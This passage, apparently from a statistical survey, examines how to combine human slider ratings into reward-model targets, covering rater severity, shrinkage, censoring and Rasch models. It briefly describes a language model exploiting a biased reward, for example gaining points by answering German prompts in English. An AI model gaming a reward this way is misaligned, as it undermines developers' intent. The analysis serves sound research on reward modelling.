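| 5 | 12.9 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| 10 | 12.9 | 12.5 | 12.1 |
| 20 | 12.9 | 12.0 | 11.9 |
| 46 | 12.9 | 11.7 | 11.7 |

With fewer than about eight answers per rater, Fisher's method is worse than not correcting, because the errors in the estimated offsets are larger than the offsets. Treating the offsets as random effects avoids this by pulling each estimate towards zero, most strongly for raters with few scores. The figures in the last column are slightly optimistic because they assume that the analyst knows $\sigma$ and $\omega$.

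If the offsets have a standard deviation of 20, the simple mean has an error of 16.3, and Fisher's method has a smaller error even when each rater scores only five answers. Correcting for offsets is worthwhile when they are large relative to the noise and raters score many of the same items. When offsets are modest and each person rates only a handful of answers, a random-effects model reduces the error by 4% at best, so a developer may reasonably decide not to use one.

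### Linkage

These figures depend on linkage, the overlap created when raters share items with many different colleagues. MacKay and colleagues draw a graph with a line between each assessor and each object that assessor scored. They prove that the solution for the offsets and values is unique, up to a constant added to all values and subtracted from all offsets, if and only if the graph is connected.

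Suppose three raters score 100 answers and three other raters score 100 different answers. Adding 10 to the quality of every answer in one group and subtracting 10 from its raters' offsets leaves every predicted rating unchanged. We therefore cannot tell from the data whether the first group had better answers or more lenient raters, and Fisher's method has no unique solution.

A random-effects model still returns an estimate, which can be misleading. Suppose the two groups' average ratings differ by 10 points, with $\tau=15$, $\omega=10$ and $\sigma=20$. The model attributes about 9 of those points to severity and only 0.6 to quality, because the average of three random offsets varies much more than the average of 100 random qualities. This is reasonable if answers were assigned to the groups at random, but if one group rated a stronger language model's answers, the correction removes most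 of a real difference in quality.

Centring each rater's scores on the same average makes a similar assumption. MacKay and colleagues point out that it ignores the possibility that one rater received better items. In PRISM, people scored answers to their own prompts and seldom rated the same item as anyone else, so a low average could come from a harsh rater or from hard questions.

A connected graph may still carry little information. In the example with two equally good answers, suppose the rater with an offset of 0 is the same person in both trios, and nobody scores anything else. Fisher's method then compares the answers using only this person's two scores, because the free offsets of the other four raters absorb their scores. The estimated difference has a standard error of 28.3 points. The difference between the simple means has a smaller typical error of 21.1 points, including both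 the spurious 13.3-point gap and noise. A random-effects model would give the shared rater a weight of 0.38 and the others 0.31 each, which reduces the spurious gap only from 13.3 to 12.3 points.

MacKay and colleagues examined a university grant competition that had this difficulty on a larger scale. Two assessors graded each of 43 proposals, so 53 unknowns (43 values and 11 biases, less one constant) had to be estimated from 86 scores. Fisher's method gave estimates of the 11 assessors' biases between −20.7 and +14.6, and only six of the ten proposals with the highest simple means stayed in the top ten under this method. MacKay and colleagues conclude that the competition needed a better assignment of assessors, which no method of combining the scores can replace.

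Developers can link raters by having many of them score a common set of items. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) uses the Measuring Hate Speech corpus to compare human and machine raters. The corpus contains 50,070 comments scored by 11,143 people, and its scale depends on a reference set of 70 comments with more than 200 ratings each. Ratings used on a common set cannot be used on new answers, so the correction has to help more than rating new answers would.

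### Shrinkage

The fraction in the formula for $\hat q_i$ pulls an item's estimate towards the overall mean. Its origin is easiest to see with the offsets left out. The simple mean of $n$ ratings differs from the item's quality by an error with variance $\sigma^2/n$, while the quality itself varies around $\mu$ with variance $\tau^2$. Weighting the two sources of information by their precision, the inverse of the variance, gives the estimate

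$$\mu+w\,(\bar y-\mu),\qquad w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n}.$$

With $\mu=70$, $\tau=15$ and $\sigma=20$, the weight $w$ is 0.36 for one rating, 0.63 for three and 0.87 for twelve. An answer with a mean of 90 from three ratings therefore has an estimated quality of about 82.6. The estimate is below 90 because high means are usually partly due to luck, and shrinkage removes the expected share of it.

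If all items have the same number of ratings, they share the same $w$, so their order and the pair accuracy of these estimates stay the same. The typical error still falls from 11.5 points to 9.1.

When answers have different numbers of ratings, the fitted model can rank them differently from the simple mean. For example, it estimates 77.2 for an answer with a single rating of 90 and 78.8 for an answer with three ratings averaging 84, so it ranks the second answer higher because more ratings support it. This is useful when a developer selects the best few of many answers, because answers with only one rating are over-represented among the highest simple means.

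### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation summarises how much of the variation in ratings comes from the items. For a single rating by a randomly chosen rater, it is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\omega^2+\sigma^2},$$

which is also the correlation between two people's ratings of the same item. With $\tau=15$, $\omega=10$ and $\sigma=20$ it is 0.31. For the mean of three such ratings, with $\omega^2$ and $\sigma^2$ divided by three, it is 0.57.

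If the same raters score all the items, their offsets do not affect comparisons, and analysts leave $\omega^2$ out of the intraclass correlation. For the mean of three ratings, the intraclass correlation is then 0.63, which equals the shrinkage weight. Patz, Junker and colleagues (2002) state this connection for school tests in *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items*. Their generalizability coefficients have the same form as this intraclass correlation and are the weights that the best estimate gives to a student's data. The rest of the weight goes to the population average.

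Even careful raters produce a low correlation when nearly all answers are good, as with coherence in HelpSteer2, because $\tau$ is then small. A high correlation doesn't prove that raters are right, since they may agree closely on a biased assessment. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) makes this point, and also argues that two raters of very different severity ought to give different scores, and that what matters is each rater's consistency with themselves.

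The same arithmetic applies to ratings that share a rater instead of an item. Two ratings of different items by one person have a correlation of $\omega^2/(\tau^2+\omega^2+\sigma^2)$, here 0.14. The effect of this correlation grows with the number of ratings each person gives. 46 ratings from one person are about as informative about the average quality of a large collection of answers as 6 ratings from different people.

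### Raters who stretch or compress the scale

Some raters use the whole slider, while others keep between 60 and 80. An offset cannot describe this difference, so the model needs a slope $a_j$ for each rater:

$$y_{ij}=\mu+b_j+a_j q_i+e_{ij}.$$

The straight lines that Raj fitted for each PRISM rater have such slopes. In a balanced design, the expected mean of an item is $\mu+\bar b+\bar a\,q_i$, where $\bar a$ is the average slope. If $\bar a$ is positive, better items have higher expected means, so with many raters the simple mean again ranks the items correctly.

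Without balance, differences in slope distort comparisons most for answers far from the overall mean. If that mean is 70, an answer with quality 90 averages 80 from raters with a slope of 0.5, but a worse answer, with quality 85, averages 92.5 from raters with a slope of 1.5. Two answers with quality 70 would both average 70, whoever scored them.

Even in a balanced design, slopes affect how efficiently the mean uses the ratings. For example, three raters might have slopes of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. If all three have noise of 20, the rater with the steepest slope is the most sensitive to quality and should get the most weight. If that rater merely exaggerates, so that noise grows in proportion to slope, the best estimate divides each rater's deviation by that rater's slope before averaging. In both cases, the simple mean's error is about 8% larger than that of the best weighting.

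Ratings are commonly prepared by rescaling every rater to the same spread, which is the right correction when raters differ in exaggeration but not when they differ in sensitivity. Distinguishing the two requires items scored by more than one rater, and estimating a rater's slope takes more data than estimating an offset. Even if the answers' qualities were known and had a standard deviation of 15, the standard error of a slope would be about 0.4 after 10 answers and 0.2 after 46.

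### The many-facet Rasch model

On a five-point scale, a constant offset in points makes little sense, since nobody can be one point more lenient than a colleague who has just given the top score. The many-facet Rasch model, which the psychometrician John Linacre introduced in 1989, moves severity to the log-odds between neighbouring categories:

$$\log\frac{\Pr(y_{ij}=k)}{\Pr(y_{ij}=k-1)}=\theta_i-\alpha_j-c_k .$$

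Here $\theta_i$ is the item's latent quality, $\alpha_j$ is the rater's severity, and $c_k$ is the threshold for moving up to category $k$. If a rater with severity 0 is equally likely to give an answer a 4 or a 5, a rater with severity 1 is $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$ times as likely to give it a 5 as a 4.

When raters answer several questions about the same thing, the model subtracts another term for each question's difficulty. Sachdeva and Boudol need this term because their raters answered ten questions about each comment. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) subtracts a similar term for each dimension on which people or language models rated a summary. Psychometricians usually call the questions "items", but here the item is the comment or summary.

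The Rasch model agrees with the simple mean in a balanced design, just as the linear model does. Multiplying the odds together shows that the probability of category $k$ is proportional to $\exp\bigl(k(\theta_i-\alpha_j)-\sum_{v\le k}c_v\bigr)$. The likelihood of an item's ratings therefore depends on $\theta_i$ only through their sum, and the best estimate solves

$$\sum_j y_{ij}=\sum_j E(y_{ij}\mid\theta_i).$$

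The right-hand side rises with $\theta_i$ and is the same function for all items that share the same raters, so a higher sum means a higher estimated quality. (As before, an item with only top scores has no finite estimate, but it still ranks first.) With a balanced design, the simple mean therefore gives the same ranking as this model, even on a coarse scale with uneven thresholds.

This agreement comes from assuming that all raters are equally consistent, which Mignemi and colleagues think may be unrealistic. Generalized versions multiply the right-hand side of the log-odds equation by a discrimination parameter $\varphi_j$, which is large for raters whose scores follow quality closely. The likelihood then depends on the weighted sum $\sum_j \varphi_j y_{ij}$, so the model can rank items differently from the simple mean even in a balanced design. This weighting is appropriate for the sensitive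 rater described above but not for the rater who exaggerates.

Defenders of the Rasch tradition prefer to keep equal weights. Sachdeva and Boudol explain that, in this tradition, poor fit is information about the raters or the questions, not a reason to change the model. This seems too strict for a developer, who wants a good training target rather than a universal measuring instrument. If one rater's scores bear little relation to anyone else's, giving that rater a lower weight is practical, provided there are enough shared items to establish the mismatch.

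The basic model also tends to overstate precision when the target is broader than a single piece of work. Patz and colleagues consider students who answer several test questions, with several raters for each answer. The standard model treats every rating as fresh evidence about the student, so with enough raters its estimate of ability appears perfectly precise, even though the student has answered no more questions. A developer who compares language models by collecting ratings of a few answers from each would have the same problem. Adding raters would make the scores of those answers more precise, but the developer would need more answers from each language model to learn how good it usually is.

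### Personal scales of any shape

Modeling raters with offsets and slopes assumes that personal scales are straight lines. *How should we aggregate ratings?* (Raban, 2024) drops this assumption. In one of its examples, two people give a film 9 out of 10. One usually gives between 3 and 7, so the 9 is exceptional praise, while the other gives only 9s and 10s, so the 9 puts the film in the bottom half of that person's range.

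According to Raban, the simple average is inconsistent, meaning that it does not converge on the true quality however many raters there are. This result assumes that every rater scores every item and that the raters are independent draws from one population. It also assumes that the true qualities have the average rater's distribution of scores, found by averaging all the raters' lowest scores, then their next-lowest scores, and so on. Finally, it assumes that after ratings are converted to this common scale, the average rating rises with true quality.

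Raban proves that, under these assumptions, the simple average is consistent if all raters agree on the order of the items, however differently they use the scale. Every rater then gives an item the same rank, so averaging the item's scores is the same as averaging everyone's scores at that rank, which converges on the true quality by assumption.

Averages can converge on the wrong values when some raters reverse the order, as Raban shows with a counterexample. Translated to a scale from 0 to 100, true qualities run from 25 to 75, and each rater's score is $50+a_j(q-50)$, where $q$ is now the quality itself. Suppose 90% of raters have $a_j=1$ and 10% have $a_j=-1$. The averages for the best and worst items then converge on 70 and 30 instead of 75 and 25. The items are still in the right order, so the error doesn't matter to a developer who only needs a ranking.

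A modified version of the example also reverses the order. Let 70% of raters have a slope of 0.6 and 30% a slope of about −1.93. The majority give the best item 65 and the worst 35, while the minority give them about 2 and 98. The averages are 46 and 54, so the majority's preferred item scores lower because the minority's ratings are more extreme. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the ratings represent. If they are votes, equalising the scales protects the majority, but if they measure how much people benefit or suffer, the strength of the minority's reaction is part of what the developer wants to know.

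Raban's alternative estimator replaces each score with the score at the same rank on the common scale, averages the results, and then stretches these averages until they have the common scale's distribution. The stretching is questionable when raters are noisy. In the crossed model with $\tau=15$ and $\sigma=20$, each person's scores have a standard deviation of 25, because noise adds to the differences between items. Averages over many raters have a standard deviation close to the correct 15, but Raban's estimator would stretch them to 25. It assumes that true qualities vary as widely as individual scores do, unlike shrinkage, which treats disagreement as noise and pulls estimates together.

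Raban also proves consistency when ratings are missing, provided that who rates what is independent of people's scales and that each person's selection of items represents their scale fairly. The guarantee requires many ratings per item, more than 70,000 if the closest items differ by 10 points on the consensus scale. Raban notes that the constants are not optimised, so many fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem does not cover items with only three ratings.

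## Theory: the combined model, and what a reward model learns from its output

To combine both corrections, an analyst can let raters differ in severity and then cut their opinions off at the ends of the scale. Rater $j$ forms an opinion of item $i$,

$$z_{ij}=\mu+q_i+b_j+e_{ij},$$

and the slider records $z_{ij}$, or the nearest limit if $z_{ij}$ falls outside the scale. For known qualities and offsets, each rating contributes a Tobit term with mean $\mu+q_i+b_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, written $f(y_{ij}\mid\mu+q_i+b_j)$ here. Since nobody knows them, the likelihood averages over all the values they could take:

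$$\mathcal L(\mu,\sigma,\tau,\omega)=\int\prod_{i,j}f(y_{ij}\mid\mu+q_i+b_j)\,\prod_i\frac1\tau\phi\!\left(\frac{q_i}{\tau}\right)\prod_j\frac1\omega\phi\!\left(\frac{b_j}{\omega}\right)dq\,db .$$

With censoring in the model, a balanced crossed design no longer guarantees the same ranking as the simple mean. Suppose a severe rater (offset −15) and a lenient rater (offset +15) score the same two answers, with noise of 20. The severe rater gives the first answer 100 and the second 80, and the lenient rater gives the first 80 and the second 100. Both simple means are 90. With known offsets and no shrinkage, the combined model estimates the qualities at about 95 and 102, so it ranks the second answer higher. This is because a rater who gives 100 may hold an opinion above 100, and the model's estimate of that opinion is higher for the lenient rater (about 124 on average) than for the severe one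 (about 111).

### Fitting the combined model

Computing the integral is the hard part. In *Scalable likelihood-based inference for limited dependent variable models*, Frazier, Loaiza-Maya and Nibbering (2026) fit a Tobit model with random effects to the pasta purchases of 203,965 households over 62 weeks. No two households share an effect, so the integral splits into one small integral per household. Quadrature, a numerical method, evaluates each one on a grid. With 30 grid points per effect, three effects require 27,000 evaluations per household, and Frazier and colleagues consider more than three effects infeasible.

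Ratings don't split this way, because each rater links many items. Even if the analyst integrates over each item's quality separately, the offsets of all linked raters must be integrated over together. With 1,000 linked raters, that integral has 1,000 dimensions.

The Laplace approximation replaces the integrand with a bell-shaped surface, because the volume under such a surface has a formula. For given values of $\mu,\sigma,\tau$ and $\omega$, the software finds the qualities and offsets at which the integrand peaks, fits a surface with the same height and curvature there, and calculates the volume under it. It then adjusts the four parameters to increase the volume and repeats the process. When no rating is at a limit, the integrand is itself bell-shaped and the result is exact. All the error therefore comes from ratings at the limits, and it tends to be largest when each effect is estimated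 from few ratings.

*Improved Laplace Approximation for Marginal Likelihoods* (2015) warns that the standard Laplace approximation is not asymptotically valid for crossed random effects and may give poor results. In an example from *Approximation Methods for Mixed Models with Probit Link Functions* (2021), which uses yes-or-no data on salamander mating, the Laplace fit took 0.3 seconds, but its standard deviations for the random effects were much too small. With ratings, this error would make the model shrink qualities and offsets too much. The error should be smaller for a slider with a tenth of its ratings at the ends, because yes-or-no data are an extreme case in which every observation shows only which side of a single cut-off it falls on. *Consistent and Scalable Composite Likelihood Estimation of Probit Models* (2023) avoids the large integral by using separate likelihoods for the rows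 and columns of the data table, which here would be items and raters.

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) replaces the integral with random draws of plausible values. The Gibbs sampler, a common form of it, repeats these steps:

1. For each rating at a limit, draw a hidden opinion from the part of the bell curve beyond that limit.
2. Draw each item's quality from a bell curve centred on its shrinkage estimate, using the hidden opinions in place of the ratings at the limits.
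3. Draw each rater's offset in the same way, from that rater's opinions minus the current item qualities.
4. Draw $\mu$ and the three standard deviations given everything else.

Once the hidden opinions are filled in, the remaining steps are the same as in an ordinary random-effects model. The average of an item's draws estimates its quality, and their spread measures the estimate's uncertainty. *Fast and Accurate Variational Inference for Models with Many Latent Variables* (2020) describes a similar Tobit model for variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the plausible values instead of sampling them.

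Sampling can be slow. *Laplace Approximations for Mixed-Effects and Gaussian Process Quantile Regression* (2026) tests two Laplace methods on 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 people. Both finished, while the Bayesian packages brms and bayesQR ran out of time. The model was a quantile regression, so the comparison is only a rough guide to a Tobit fit.

Frazier and colleagues take one round of draws, then move the parameters slightly in the direction that makes the completed data more likely. They repeat this 100,000 times and average the last 25,000 parameter values. They prove that the result approaches the exact maximum likelihood estimate, but the proof assumes independent households. Raters who share items are not independent, so the proof does not directly apply to them.

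### Where the fit fails

Ratings at a limit of the scale weaken the linkage between raters. If two raters scored the same ten answers and both gave every answer 100, those scores barely help to tell which rater is more lenient.

When a rater has given only a few ratings, the model's estimate of that rater's offset stays close to zero. For example, if offsets have a standard deviation of 10, noise has a standard deviation of 20 and the item qualities are known, the estimated offset is 20% of the rater's average deviation from those qualities after one rating, 56% after five and 92% after 46.

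The estimated variance of the offsets can also be exactly zero when the true variance is not. Software estimates it from how much more the raters' averages differ than noise alone would explain, and reports zero if they differ less. If five raters score the same five answers, again with standard deviations of 10 for the offsets and 20 for the noise, and no ratings reach the limits, the usual estimate (restricted maximum likelihood) is zero about 23% of the time. The model then makes no correction for the raters' offsets. With 20 raters and ten answers, this almost never happens. A mild prior on $\omega$ prevents it in small datasets.

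Items whose ratings are all 100 get a finite estimate, but, as before, it comes largely from the assumed spread of qualities. The model distinguishes these items only by their raters' severity and the number of ratings, which is little help to a developer who adopted censoring to tell excellent answers apart.

### Two ways to use the model

A developer can first fit the combined model without using the text, then train the reward model to predict the estimated qualities with a squared-error loss. This leaves the training code unchanged and lets the developer inspect the targets before using them.

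Shrinkage can mislead a reward model when some kinds of answer get more ratings than others. It gives the best estimate for a single item, but it pulls items with fewer ratings more strongly toward the overall mean. With an overall mean of 70, $\tau=15$ and $\sigma=20$, coding answers of quality 90 with one rating each get an average target of 77.2, while essays of quality 85 with three ratings each get 79.4. A reward model can tell code from essays, so it learns to score the coding answers lower even though they are better. The simple mean doesn't have this problem. A developer who wants corrected targets should remove the shrinkage of the item qualities before training and instead give less weight to items with few ratings.

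In the one-step approach, the reward model's score takes the place of the item's quality, and the developer trains it together with the rater offsets. Let $r_i$ be the score for item $i$. On a scale from 0 to 100, the loss is

$$\begin{aligned}
&\sum_{0<y_{ij}<100}\left[\frac{(y_{ij}-r_i-b_j)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\log\sigma\right]
-\sum_{y_{ij}=100}\log\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{100-r_i-b_j}{\sigma}\right)\right]\\
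&\quad-\sum_{y_{ij}=0}\log\Phi\!\left(\frac{-r_i-b_j}{\sigma}\right)
+\sum_j\frac{b_j^2}{2\omega^2}.
\end{aligned}$$

The last term shrinks the offsets. After training, the developer drops them and uses $r_i$ alone.

With $\sigma=20$ and no offset, a rating of 100 moves a score of 80 as far as a rating of about 110 would under squared error. It still pushes a score of 115 slightly upwards, whereas squared error would pull that score back towards 100. If every rating in a region of text is 100, the score there keeps rising until training ends or something else in the training procedure stops it.

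The developer also can't learn $\omega$ by adding the missing $\log\omega$ term for each rater to the loss and running gradient descent on all the parameters, because the loss then falls without limit as $\omega$ and all the offsets shrink to zero together. The developer can avoid this by choosing the $\omega$ that gives the most accurate predictions of held-out ratings, or by sampling the offsets, as the Gibbs sampler does.

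One-step training with rater terms is an old idea. *Learning Supervised Topic Models for Classification and Regression from Crowds* (2018) estimates a bias and a precision for each rater along with the predictor. *Deep learning from crowds* (2017) adds a final layer to a neural network with an offset, a slope or both for each rater. It found that offsets alone worked best for predicting ratings of text. The review *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) notes that ordinary backpropagation can train such a layer. As Raj points out, standard reward-model training drops the rater's identity.

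One-step training has the advantage of linking raters through the text. Two raters who never scored the same answer may have scored similar ones, and the reward model's predictions make it possible to compare their severity. This could help with data like PRISM, where people mostly rated answers to their own prompts. It works only if the reward model predicts quality well enough that the remaining differences between a rater's scores and the predictions mostly reflect severity. If someone asked only about tax law, their low scores could mean that they rate harshly or that language models handle the topic badly, and the data offer little to distinguish the two.

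### When an average loses nothing

By the earlier identity for squared error, training on every rating is equivalent to training on item means, each weighted by its number of ratings $n_i$. If the offsets are known, the same is true with the means taken over the corrected ratings, $y_{ij}-b_j$. So for squared error, the one-step approach can differ from the two-step one only in how it estimates the offsets.

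The weights $n_i$ are too uneven if the reward model misses part of an item's quality, because more ratings of the same item don't reduce that part of the error. If the missed part has a standard deviation of $\kappa$, the best weight is proportional to $1/(\kappa^2+\sigma^2/n_i)$. With $\kappa=10$ and $\sigma=20$, an item with twelve ratings should count 3.75 times as much as an item with one, not twelve times.

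A censored loss has no such identity. Ratings of 70, 100 and 100 have the same mean as three ratings of 90, but only the first set contains opinions that may exceed the scale. A developer who averages before applying the censored loss would treat both sets as an ordinary 90. If the model has no rater terms, the developer needs only the number of ratings at each limit of the scale, and the number and mean of the rest.

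For yes-or-no labels, whether aggregation loses information depends on the kind of aggregate. If $p$ is the predicted probability of a yes and each $y_j$ is 0 or 1, the usual cross-entropy loss satisfies

$$-\sum_{j=1}^n\bigl[y_j\log p+(1-y_j)\log(1-p)\bigr]=-n\bigl[\bar y\log p+(1-\bar y)\log(1-p)\bigr].$$

Training on separate labels is therefore equivalent to training on the share of yes labels, which is their simple mean. Training on a majority vote is not equivalent, because the vote turns 2 out of 3 and 3 out of 3 into the same label. Papers on whether to aggregate labels usually aggregate by majority vote, so the method in their comparisons that is closest to a simple mean of slider ratings is the one that keeps labels separate.

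### Evidence from yes-or-no labels

*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) analyses a linear classifier trained on $m$ yes-or-no labels per item. If the paper's logistic model of the raters is right, the error variance of the classifier's direction falls as $1/m$ with all labels but only as $1/\sqrt m$ with majority votes. A majority vote is informative only for borderline items, about a $1/\sqrt m$ share of the data, because its outcome is nearly certain for the others. Training on majority votes also makes the classifier overconfident, because it learns the probability that a majority says yes instead of the probability that one person does.

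The ranking changes if the model of the raters is wrong. The variance of a classifier fitted to all labels then stops falling with $m$, while majority voting keeps improving at its slower rate. A wrong assumption about how raters respond affects every rater of an item alike, so adding raters doesn't reduce the resulting error. Cheng and colleagues show that fitting to all labels with consistent estimates of each rater's reliability restores the $1/m$ rate. A Tobit likelihood for slider ratings needs similar care, because its advantage also depends on a correct model of the raters.

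Their experiments support using all labels rather than majority votes. On 108 photographs of two similar bird species, with 39 labels per photograph, using all labels gave better accuracy and calibration. On CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small images with about 50 labels each, the two methods differed little at first because raters were unanimous on over 80% of the images. A gap appeared when the researchers kept only the 441 images on which at most 90% of raters agreed.

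Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *To Aggregate or Not?*, ask when separate labels beat an aggregate if the goal is to predict the correct class. They compare upper bounds on the error. For $N$ items with $K$ labels each, the bound for separate labels is lower when

$$\frac{\alpha_K}{1-1/\sqrt{\eta_K}}\le\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2N}} .$$

Here $\alpha_K$ is how much aggregation lowers the share of wrong labels, $\eta_K$ is the factor by which the extra labels enlarge the effective dataset, and $\delta$ is the allowed chance that the bound fails. Wei and colleagues conclude that developers should keep labels separate when noise is high or raters are few. Aggregation helps less when labels are noisier. With three raters, majority voting cuts an error rate of 20% to 10.4%, but a rate of 40% only to 35.2%.

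The case for keeping labels separate with few raters is weaker than Wei and colleagues suggest. Their formula for $\eta_K$ gives values below 1 for up to about 20 raters, and they then set $\eta_K$ to 1. This makes the left side of the condition infinite, so the bound favours aggregation for three raters. On CIFAR-10N, a set of images with three human labels each and about 18% errors, separate labels scored 89.77% and majority votes 89.52% with the standard loss. The p-value for this comparison across three losses was 0.708, and Wei and colleagues wrongly treat p-values above 0.05 as evidence of a difference. Their clearest results on human labels favour majority voting, which did better on CIFAR-10H, where errors are rarer, with p-values of 0.033 for fewer than 15 raters and below 0.001 for more.

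The two groups used different criteria, which is why this result seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues' result on the same images. Cheng and colleagues scored their classifiers only on disputed images, by how well they predicted the raters' own labels. Majority voting discards information about disagreement, and that information matters for predicting raters' labels but much less for finding the correct class of an easy image.

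### What squared error learns

How much does a reward model need clean targets? For any target $t$ and any score $r$ that depends only on the text,

$$E\bigl[(t-r)^2\bigr]=E\bigl[(t-E[t\mid\text{text}])^2\bigr]+E\bigl[(E[t\mid\text{text}]-r)^2\bigr].$$

Training can reduce only the last term, which is smallest when $r=E[t\mid\text{text}]$. Given enough data and a flexible enough model, the reward model therefore learns the average target for each kind of text, and errors in individual targets affect what it learns only by changing that average.

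Away from the ends of the scale, the simple mean of an item's ratings has the expected value

$$E[\bar y_i\mid\text{text}]=\mu+E[q_i\mid\text{text}]+E[\bar b_i\mid\text{text}].$$

If raters are assigned answers at random, the last term is the same constant for every text. A harsh rater lowers the scores of good and bad answers alike, so the reward model learns the same ranking as it would from corrected ratings. This is the strongest argument for the simple mean in reward modelling. Rater severity can badly distort a comparison between two items, as in the example with a spurious gap of 13.3 points, without changing the ranking a model learns from thousands of items.

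The argument fails when rater severity is correlated with features of the text. Suppose one vendor's raters score 8 points lower than everyone else, and this vendor handles all German answers. The reward model learns to score German answers 8 points lower, and collecting more ratings in the same way only makes this wrong estimate more precise. If every draft for a German prompt is in German, the penalty cancels when the drafts are compared. But a language model trained on this reward can gain 8 points by answering German prompts in English. The same can happen with topic, answer length or the language model that wrote the answer, if any of these affects who rates the answer.

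Rater terms do not reliably remove such a bias, and the two approaches can err in opposite directions. In the earlier example of two unlinked groups whose ratings differed by 10 points, the random-effects model attributed about 9 points to severity. One-step training would attribute all 10 to quality if an answer's text reveals its group, because the loss penalises offsets but not the reward model's scores. Neither result is based on evidence about the raters. Assigning raters at random solves the problem for the simple mean as well, and having both vendors score some German answers lets a model estimate the difference between them.

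Averaging more ratings does not remove compression at the ends of the scale either, because compression changes the expected target. Random differences in severity add slightly to the compression. With offsets of 10, the average rating of answers with a latent quality of 90 drops from 86.0 to 85.2, because the scale's upper limit cuts off lenient raters' high opinions more often. The average ratings still rank answers correctly as long as similar answers have similar spread.

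The spread also comes from differences in quality between answers that the reward model can't tell apart. Suppose two kinds of answer have an average latent quality of 90, but quality within one kind varies with a standard deviation of 15 that the reward model can't predict. The expected rating of that kind is 84.2, compared with 86.0 for the other. Near the top of the scale, training on simple means therefore gives the reward model a mild preference for answers whose quality it can predict.

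### Small datasets and strong optimisation

With limited data, random errors in the targets do not average out completely. The table shows their effect on a linear reward model with 100 normally distributed features that determine quality exactly. Each answer has three ratings from different raters, with noise of 20 and offsets of 10. The table gives the model's typical error on new answers and the average gain in quality from picking the highest-scoring of 16 drafts, whose true qualities have a standard deviation of 10. Picking by perfect scores would gain 17.7 points.

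| Answers rated | Error, simple mean | Error, known offsets | Gain, simple mean | Gain, known offsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 13.0 | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 16.2 | 16.5 |
| 10,000 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 17.5 | 17.5 |

Correcting for rater severity improves the result by 0.7 points with 200 answers and by almost nothing with 10,000. These gains are upper limits for this setting, because real severity offsets have to be estimated.

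These figures assume that each rater sees a random selection of answers. When people write their own prompts, each tends to stick to certain subjects, so a topic's ratings partly reflect how severe its raters happen to be. The error variance of a topic's estimated effect then grows by a factor of roughly $1+(n-1)\rho_x\rho_y$, where $n$ is the number of ratings per person, $\rho_x$ is how strongly topics cluster by person, and $\rho_y$ is the correlation between one person's ratings. With 46 ratings per person, $\rho_x=0.3$ and the earlier figure of $\rho_y=0.14$, the factor is about 2.9, so 10,000 ratings give about as much information about topics as 3,500 independent ones. Adding rater terms to the model can recover some of this loss, and collecting fewer ratings from each of more raters would also help.

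Optimisation is a harder test because it favours high-scoring answers, including those with mistakenly high scores. Best-of-16 selection mostly picks from ordinary drafts, but reinforcement learning can move the language model towards answers unlike any in the training data. There, the reward model has to extrapolate to estimate $E[t\mid\text{text}]$, and the averaging argument doesn't apply. For such answers, collecting new ratings probably matters more than choosing between a simple mean and a combined model.

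Compression matters more in reinforcement learning than in picking the best draft, because the size of a reward difference counts as well as its sign. Developers usually penalise the language model for moving away from its starting point. With penalty strength $\lambda$, the ideal model multiplies the original probability of an answer with reward $r$ by a factor proportional to $\exp(r/\lambda)$. With $\lambda=10$, a gap of 15 points multiplies the odds of the better answer by 4.5, but the compressed gap of 8.2 between latent qualities of 90 and 105 multiplies them by only 2.3. Lowering $\lambda$ to restore the factor of 4.5 would raise the factor for a 15-point gap in the middle of the scale to about 15.

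### Errors that raters share

Some errors affect many raters at once. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that stressful working conditions may change what raters reward, for example by making them favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, and nobody has measured the effect in ratings used to train reward models.

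They calculate two separate effects of shared conditions. First, if a fraction $f$ of comparisons comes from raters in an altered state, and that state raises the probability of choosing a certain kind of answer by $\delta$, the overall probability rises by $f\delta$, even if raters err independently. Second, correlation between raters makes the average less precise. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within groups, the average is about as precise as one from 48 independent judgements, so a developer who treats them as 1,000 independent judgements would be far too confident in it.

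Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk then calculate how the shift affects training. If 20% of comparisons are affected and $\delta=0.15$, an even choice becomes 53 to 47, and a Bradley-Terry reward model that fits it exactly gives the favoured answer 0.12 more reward. The odds that the trained language model produces that answer grow by a factor of $\exp(0.12/\lambda)$, which is 3.3 for $\lambda=0.1$. The inputs are illustrative, but the calculation shows how strong optimisation could turn a barely noticeable bias in the comparisons into a regular pattern in the model's answers.

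The combined model would not remove a bias toward validating answers, because a rater's offset is the same for every answer. If all raters share the bias, their ratings look exactly as they would if validating answers were better. Timestamps and work histories could reveal the bias, for instance if the same people reward validation more after working for hours with distressing material. The developer could then add time on task to the model, or ask rested raters to rescore a sample.

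## Simulations in which the true quality is known

In a simulation, the researcher sets the true quality of each item, generates ratings from those values, and checks how close each method's estimates are to them. Simulations can also cover cases that are hard to analyze with formulas, such as datasets where most raters have only a few items in common.

The drawback is that the researcher also decides how the ratings arise. If a random-effects model generates the ratings, the same model will usually fit them well, whether or not real people rate that way. A simulation is more convincing if it generates ratings in several ways and assigns raters to items as a real project did.

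### Political experts as raters

*IRT models for expert-coded panel data* (Marquardt and Pemstein, 2017) copied the rating pattern of Varieties of Democracy, a research project in which experts score countries year by year. Each item was one country in one year, and experts scored its citizens' freedom from political killings on a five-point scale. Nearly every item had at least five raters. The average expert scored 83 items from only about two countries, so few shared raters linked the countries.

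Marquardt and Pemstein used the averages of the real scores as the true values, after rescaling them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then replaced every real score with a simulated one. A simulated rater's opinion is the true value times the rater's reliability, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. Four thresholds turn this opinion into a score from 1 to 5.

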